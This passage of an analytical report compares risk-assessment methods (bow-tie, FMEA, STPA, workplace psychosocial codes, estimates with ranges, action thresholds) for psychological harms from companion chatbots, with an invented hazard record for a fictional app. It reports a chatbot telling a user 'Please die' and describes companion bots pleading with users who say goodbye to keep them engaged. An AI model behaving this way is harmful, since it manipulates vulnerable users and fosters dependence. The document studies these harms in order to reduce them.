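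Later that month, psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups met in North Carolina for the first conference of the AI Psychological Research Coalition, an event also covered by Chatterjee (2026), in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*. The coalition announced the outcome in *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026). According to SmarterArticles, participants agreed on seven urgent areas of research:

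- mental illness, including crises and deaths
- cognitive functioning, including learning
- social functioning, including attachment and relationships
- emotion regulation and identity
- overreliance and dependency
- epistemology and information
- human development, especially in children and adolescents

They also planned shared research infrastructure and a literature review that they would keep updating. The list of subjects covers most of the harms a risk assessor would worry about, including some that people may not notice in themselves, but the studies that could produce rates have yet to be done.

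The coalition describes its literature review as a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy. Campaigners can help find people who have been harmed, but how they look for them affects what the evidence can show. The group launched in February 2026, apparently as the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition. At the launch, one of its partners, the children's advocacy organisation Fairplay (2026), invited adults to submit anonymous stories if they or someone they knew had experienced significant changes in behaviour, mood or relationships after prolonged AI use. This is a sensible way to discover unfamiliar harms, but it leaves out people who used AI for just as long and noticed no change.

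Other groups have asked for evidence that would be more useful for estimating likelihood. SmarterArticles reports that a World Health Organization workshop in January 2026 recommended tracking long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence, and that a paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry* called for comparative trials and standardised safety testing of AI in mental health care. Prinstein wants long studies, but researchers who enrolled 12-year-olds today would have to wait until 2032 for them to turn 18, and by then the participants would probably be using very different chatbots.

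## Which methods can repair or replace the risk matrix for these harms?

A company that wants to release a companion app this year can't wait until 2032 to find out what such apps do to children. It has to decide using poor evidence, but it can organise that evidence without a risk matrix. It could compare the app with an accepted activity, as review boards do, or count the years of healthy life lost. Engineers and workplace safety regulators use other methods that need less data.

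### Bow-tie analysis

A bow-tie diagram has one unwanted event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The analyst adds preventive barriers on the left to stop the causes from leading to the event, and reactive barriers on the right to limit the damage. Detailed versions also show what could make a barrier fail.

The York group's diagram covers toxic output, or abusive or harmful messages from a chatbot. Fearnley and colleagues mention a user who asked Google's Gemini a true-or-false question about households led by grandparents. Gemini replied that the user was a burden on society and added "Please die." The table compares some entries from their diagram with possible entries for dependence.

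| Part of the diagram | Toxic output (York) | Dependence (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Developers monitor the system too little | The chatbot pleads when users say goodbye |
| Preventive barrier | More testing that tries to provoke bad replies | Neutral goodbyes |
| Central event | The chatbot produces toxic output | A user tries to cut down and fails |
| Consequence | Minor or major psychological harm | Lost sleep, lost friends |
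| Reactive barrier | Limits on how much a user can interact | Help with cutting down |

Bow-tie analysis avoids arithmetic on labels. It can link one event to both minor and major harm, so the team doesn't have to choose a single severity. The team also has to say what it will do about each cause. The method works well for toxic output, which happens at a definite moment.

Slow dependence has no such moment. A failed attempt to cut down is observable, but it comes late, and the contented man who dropped his friends never tries to cut down. The team could put the chatbot's plea in the middle, but a single plea does almost no harm. It could also choose a limit, such as two hours a day for a month, but nothing in particular happens when a user crosses it.

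Dependence can also reinforce itself. A lonely person may talk to the chatbot, see friends less and become lonelier. Loneliness then belongs on both sides of the diagram, as a cause and an effect, but the diagram runs only from left to right. It also gives no estimate of how often this happens.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists each function or step a product is supposed to perform and the ways it could go wrong, then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. Severity and occurrence are much like the two axes of a risk matrix. The detection score is high when the team is unlikely to notice the failure. The team multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number" and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

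| Invented failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot encourages a suicidal user | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |
| Chatbot pleads with a user who says goodbye | 3 | 8 | 9 | 216 |

The detection score is an improvement for these harms, because users may not notice manipulation and seldom complain about it. But the team is still multiplying labels, now three instead of two. In the example, pleading comes out 2.7 times as urgent as encouraging suicide, a ratio with no meaning. A team would do better to keep the list of failures and ignore the priority numbers.

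FMEA can also miss a harmful feature that works as intended. If the team describes a function as "keep the user talking", a plea that persuades the user to stay counts as a failure only if somebody has also written down "let users leave when they want to".

### System-theoretic process analysis

The safety engineers Leveson and Thomas developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents in which every part may work properly but the parts interact badly. The analyst first lists the losses that people want to avoid, and these can include loss of autonomy. Next comes a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information comes back. The analyst then goes through each control action and asks how it could be unsafe. For a companion chatbot that comforts its users, the answers might be:

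| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It doesn't happen when it should | The chatbot ignores a user in despair |
| It happens when it shouldn't | The chatbot reassures a user that a delusion is true |
| It comes too early or too late | The chatbot suggests calling a friend after the friends have gone |
| It goes on too long or stops too soon | The chatbot comforts the same user for four hours every night |

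The last row has a place for diffuse harm. None of the comforting replies needs to be bad by itself.

Finally, the analyst asks why the unsafe action might happen. A company may see how long people chat and how they rate the replies, but not whether they sleep or see their friends. It might then take long sessions as a sign that users are happy. In STPA's terms, the company lacks feedback and has a wrong model of the process it controls. The remedy is to collect the missing information, for example by asking users about their sleep.

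Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted STPA for AI after trying it on a sepsis warning system for premature babies, an automatic insulin pump and image generators. They point out that the sepsis model could be acceptably accurate when tested alone, but a doctor who trusts it too much could still make a wrong diagnosis. In their version of STPA, an AI system can be either the controller or the thing controlled. If a hospital requires doctors to use the warnings, the system partly controls the doctors. An assistant could also partly control the shop owner who asks it about nearly every decision, although nobody would have required the owner to use it.

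STPA needs no probabilities, so a team can use it before anyone knows how common a harm is. For the same reason, it lists problems without ranking them. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that a diagram of control and feedback captures social influence poorly. This is a serious limit for companion chatbots, where social influence is often the hazard. The result also depends on what the analyst decides to include, so the researchers suggest that several analysts work separately and compare their lists.

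### What happened when researchers tried them

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to text-to-image tools. They gathered information from 15 artists and 8 industry experts, then analysed how developers prepare the training data, how they build the model into a product and how a film-maker uses it. Across these stages they listed 47 failure modes and 47 unsafe control actions, with some overlap.

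Both methods revealed a social harm that the researchers had not seen discussed before. A filter meant to remove non-English words from the training data might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the tool might not respond correctly to artists from those groups who use them. Only STPA revealed problems between teams, such as a responsible-AI team sending its filtering requirements to the product team too late.

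This is decent evidence that engineers' methods can uncover social harms, but it doesn't show that they uncover most of them or that anyone is safer afterwards. Rismani and colleagues say that such an analysis is hard to validate because it predicts failures that haven't happened. The evidence also comes from image generators, which don't form relationships with their users.

In an earlier study, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The interviewees liked the structure of both FMEA and STPA, but many doubted that their employers would make time for these methods. One researcher described the trouble with scoring likelihood: "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". Unlike FMEA, STPA doesn't require that score, but it was less familiar, and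 people wanted proof that it worked before they learned it. These were first impressions from interviews that mostly lasted an hour.

### How workplaces assess psychological hazards

Employers have to deal with slow psychological harm too. Overwork, bullying and isolation can make people ill over months, often without any single incident. Safety regulators call these psychosocial hazards.

ISO 45003 (ISO, 2021) is the international guidance on psychosocial risk for employers of any size. It defines this risk as a combination of the likelihood of exposure to a hazard and the severity of the illness or injury that could result. This resembles the risk matrix, but employers can often observe exposure directly instead of forecasting it, for example by counting the staff who work alone at night. ISO also tells employers to consult workers regularly and to study surveys, questionnaires and absence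 records.

Australia has turned this approach into official codes. The federal code is the Australian Government's *Work Health and Safety (Managing Psychosocial Hazards at Work) Code of Practice* (2024). South Australia's is SafeWork SA's *Managing Psychosocial Hazards at Work Code of Practice* (2026), in force since February. Employers there consider how long and how often workers face a hazard, and how severe the exposure is. They must also consider hazards together. For instance, a violent incident is more likely to harm someone who already has little support at work.

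A risk matrix rates a companion app's flattery, late-night notifications and pleas to stay when the user says goodbye one at a time. An assessor following the South Australian code would also see that these mild exposures happen every night for months and reinforce one another, but would still have to judge how much the combination matters.

The legal test is also useful. It requires an employer to reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and the employer can cite cost only after assessing the risk and the ways to reduce it. SafeWork SA lets an employer who already knows the risk and how to control it act first and check the results afterwards. By that reasoning, a company could remove the pleading goodbyes before agreeing whether to rate them 2 or 3. Like the ISO/IEC guide, the regulator puts better design first, so a company would change the app before telling users to take more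 breaks.

The South Australian code has no formula for combining duration, frequency and severity, so two employers could weigh the same facts differently. Under the code, employers should also give less weight to subjective information. That is sensible when one angry complaint is the only evidence, but distress is subjective, and an employer who doesn't want to know about it could use the instruction to dismiss it. Anonymous surveys help, and employers in Britain can use a validated questionnaire that, according to HSE Network (2026), covers demands, control, support, relationships, role and change. The answers would help them understand strain at work, but chatbot users would need different questions.

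Employers also assess themselves, and they depend on staff to report hazards. SafeWork SA says people may not report a hazard because they see it as part of the job, think it isn't serious enough, or fear the consequences. App users have even less of a voice than workers, who can elect health and safety representatives whom the employer must consult. Users of a chatbot usually don't know one another.

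### Estimates with ranges

A team that wants numbers can write down a range for each uncertain quantity instead of choosing a category. For dependence over a year, a simple model is

cases caused = users × share who become dependent × share of those cases due to the app.

Suppose the app has a million users. The team estimates, each with 90% confidence, that 0.5% to 3% of users become dependent and that the app causes 10% to 60% of those cases. The lowest figures give 500 cases caused by the app, and the highest give 18,000. Both estimates are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so a computer can draw thousands of random pairs from the two ranges and multiply each pair. If the estimates are independent and their errors are proportional, 90% of the results fall between about 850 and 10,700 cases, with a median of 3,000.

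These are real quantities, so multiplying them is valid. Analysts can also use the model to see what is worth researching. For example, if a randomised trial narrowed the app's share of responsibility to between 20% and 30%, the estimated range for the number of cases would shrink to about 1,200 to 7,500.

However, the starting ranges may be guesses, and people are often too sure of their guesses. Running a guess through a computer can make it look like a measurement. The model also estimates the number of cases but not their severity. Still, a manager can see from "850 to 10,700" how uncertain the team is, which "likelihood 5" would not show.

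### Thresholds that trigger action

After release, a company can replace some guesses with observations. It chooses a measure, sets a threshold and decides in advance what it will do if the measure exceeds that threshold. The company then checks the likelihood every few months, so its initial estimate doesn't need to be right.

Suppose a company surveys 2,000 of its app's users each quarter and has promised to act if more than 5% say they have tried to cut down and failed. If the true rate is 4%, only about 1% of surveys would exceed the threshold by chance. If the rate rises to 6%, about 97% would exceed it, and at exactly 5%, about half would. With only 200 people per survey, false alarms would be far more common. These calculations assume that respondents are typical of all users, but people who use the app compulsively or are ashamed of using it may not reply.

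The company has to set the threshold before it sees the results. Murphy and Matthews describe "normalized deviance", the gradual acceptance of lower safety standards that often comes before a major failure. A team that measures 5.2% against a threshold of 5% might decide that 5% was always too strict, and a year later might say the same of 6%. Publishing the threshold and naming a person who must act if it is exceeded help, because the company would then be embarrassed to change it.

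Thresholds have a moral limit, since the company learns about harm only after some users have suffered it. Percentage thresholds don't work for suicide, which is too rare for a survey to measure and too serious to wait for cases to accumulate. One credible report of suicide should be enough to start an investigation.

### A full record for one hazard

A company can combine parts of these methods in one written record per hazard. The example below is for Tansy, a companion app with 200,000 adult users. The app and all figures about it are invented.

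| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Tansy pleads when users say goodbye, and messages them at night if they have been away |
| Exposed groups | All users; particularly people who live alone, are recently bereaved or have a history of depression |
| Pathway | Evening comfort → longer sessions → less sleep and fewer plans with friends → more loneliness → more evening comfort |
| Measure | Has tried to cut down and failed, plus questions on sleep, work and friends; clinicians interview those who report serious effects |
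| Unit of likelihood | One person, in the six months after starting to use Tansy |
| Severity profile, per 1,000 people | 25 can't cut down but have no other problem (range 19 to 33); 12 also lose sleep or neglect friends for a month or more (8 to 18); 3 become depressed or lose most of their friends (1 to 7); suicide unknown |
| Strength of evidence | Good that pleading delays goodbyes in short experiments; fairly good that warmer chatbots increase attachment; weak that Tansy caused the 40 cases |
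| Trigger | More than 5% in any quarterly survey have tried to cut down and failed, or one credible report of a suicidal crisis linked to Tansy |
| Response | The head of product stops all changes meant to increase use, starts an investigation within a week and publishes the result |
| **Matrix cell this would replace** | **Severity 2, likelihood 5: score 10, medium** |

The figure of 40 cases per 1,000 comes from a survey of 2,000 people who had started using Tansy six months earlier. The survey includes people who have since stopped using it, because asking only current users would miss anyone who quit after a bad experience. The ranges account only for random sampling error, not for dishonest answers or for people who would have become just as unhappy without the app.

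Tansy's measure also has a fairly low threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes emotional dependence as involving intense need and craving, unhealthy submission, and patterns such as self-deception, so many of the 40 might not qualify. Tansy's makers could get better evidence about the cause by giving a random half of new users neutral goodbyes and no night-time messages, then comparing the two groups after six months.

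They should also respond carefully. If Tansy suddenly became cold, its users might grieve, as Replika's did when they lost erotic role-play, and the change would hurt the people it was meant to help. Removing the pleas and keeping the rest of the character would be safer.

The rater who chose the matrix cell was thinking of the typical case, a user who can't cut down but is otherwise fine. Another rater might think of the 3 people in 1,000 who become depressed or lose most of their friends, and choose severity 3. That rate is still above one in 1,000, so the score on the kettle's grid becomes 15, which is high. Neither rater has made a mistake. With the record, they don't have to choose between the two cases, and it remains useful if they disagree.

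The strongest practical argument against such records is the time they take. In the image-generator study, each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, not counting the workshops and interviews. If each record took 12 hours, a product with 20 hazards would need 240 hours, or six weeks of one person's time, before any spending on surveys or clinicians. A large company can spare that time, but a start-up with four employees may copy a competitor's records instead of writing its own.

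Teams can limit the work these methods require. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends a trial in which one or two people analyse a single threat. Someone already working in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks, and much of the first analysis can often be reused. A team could also write full records only for its most worrying hazards. If it chose them with a risk matrix, a low rating might exclude the slow harms that need a record. It would be better to ask whether a harm could build up without users noticing, and whether it could ruin or end someone's life.

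Records are also harder to compare than matrix scores. A regulator with 50 apps to check can sort 50 scores in a minute, but would need days to read 50 records. The quick comparison isn't worth much, though, if each company defined "severity 2" differently. Companies could make records easier to compare by agreeing on one measure and one unit, such as failed attempts to cut down in the first six months, but they are some way from doing so. Even for safety behaviour, which is easier to test than dependence, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) found no reproducible numerical framework that compared released products under identical conditions.

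Even a shared measure wouldn't tell the regulator how to weigh a few severe cases against many mild ones.
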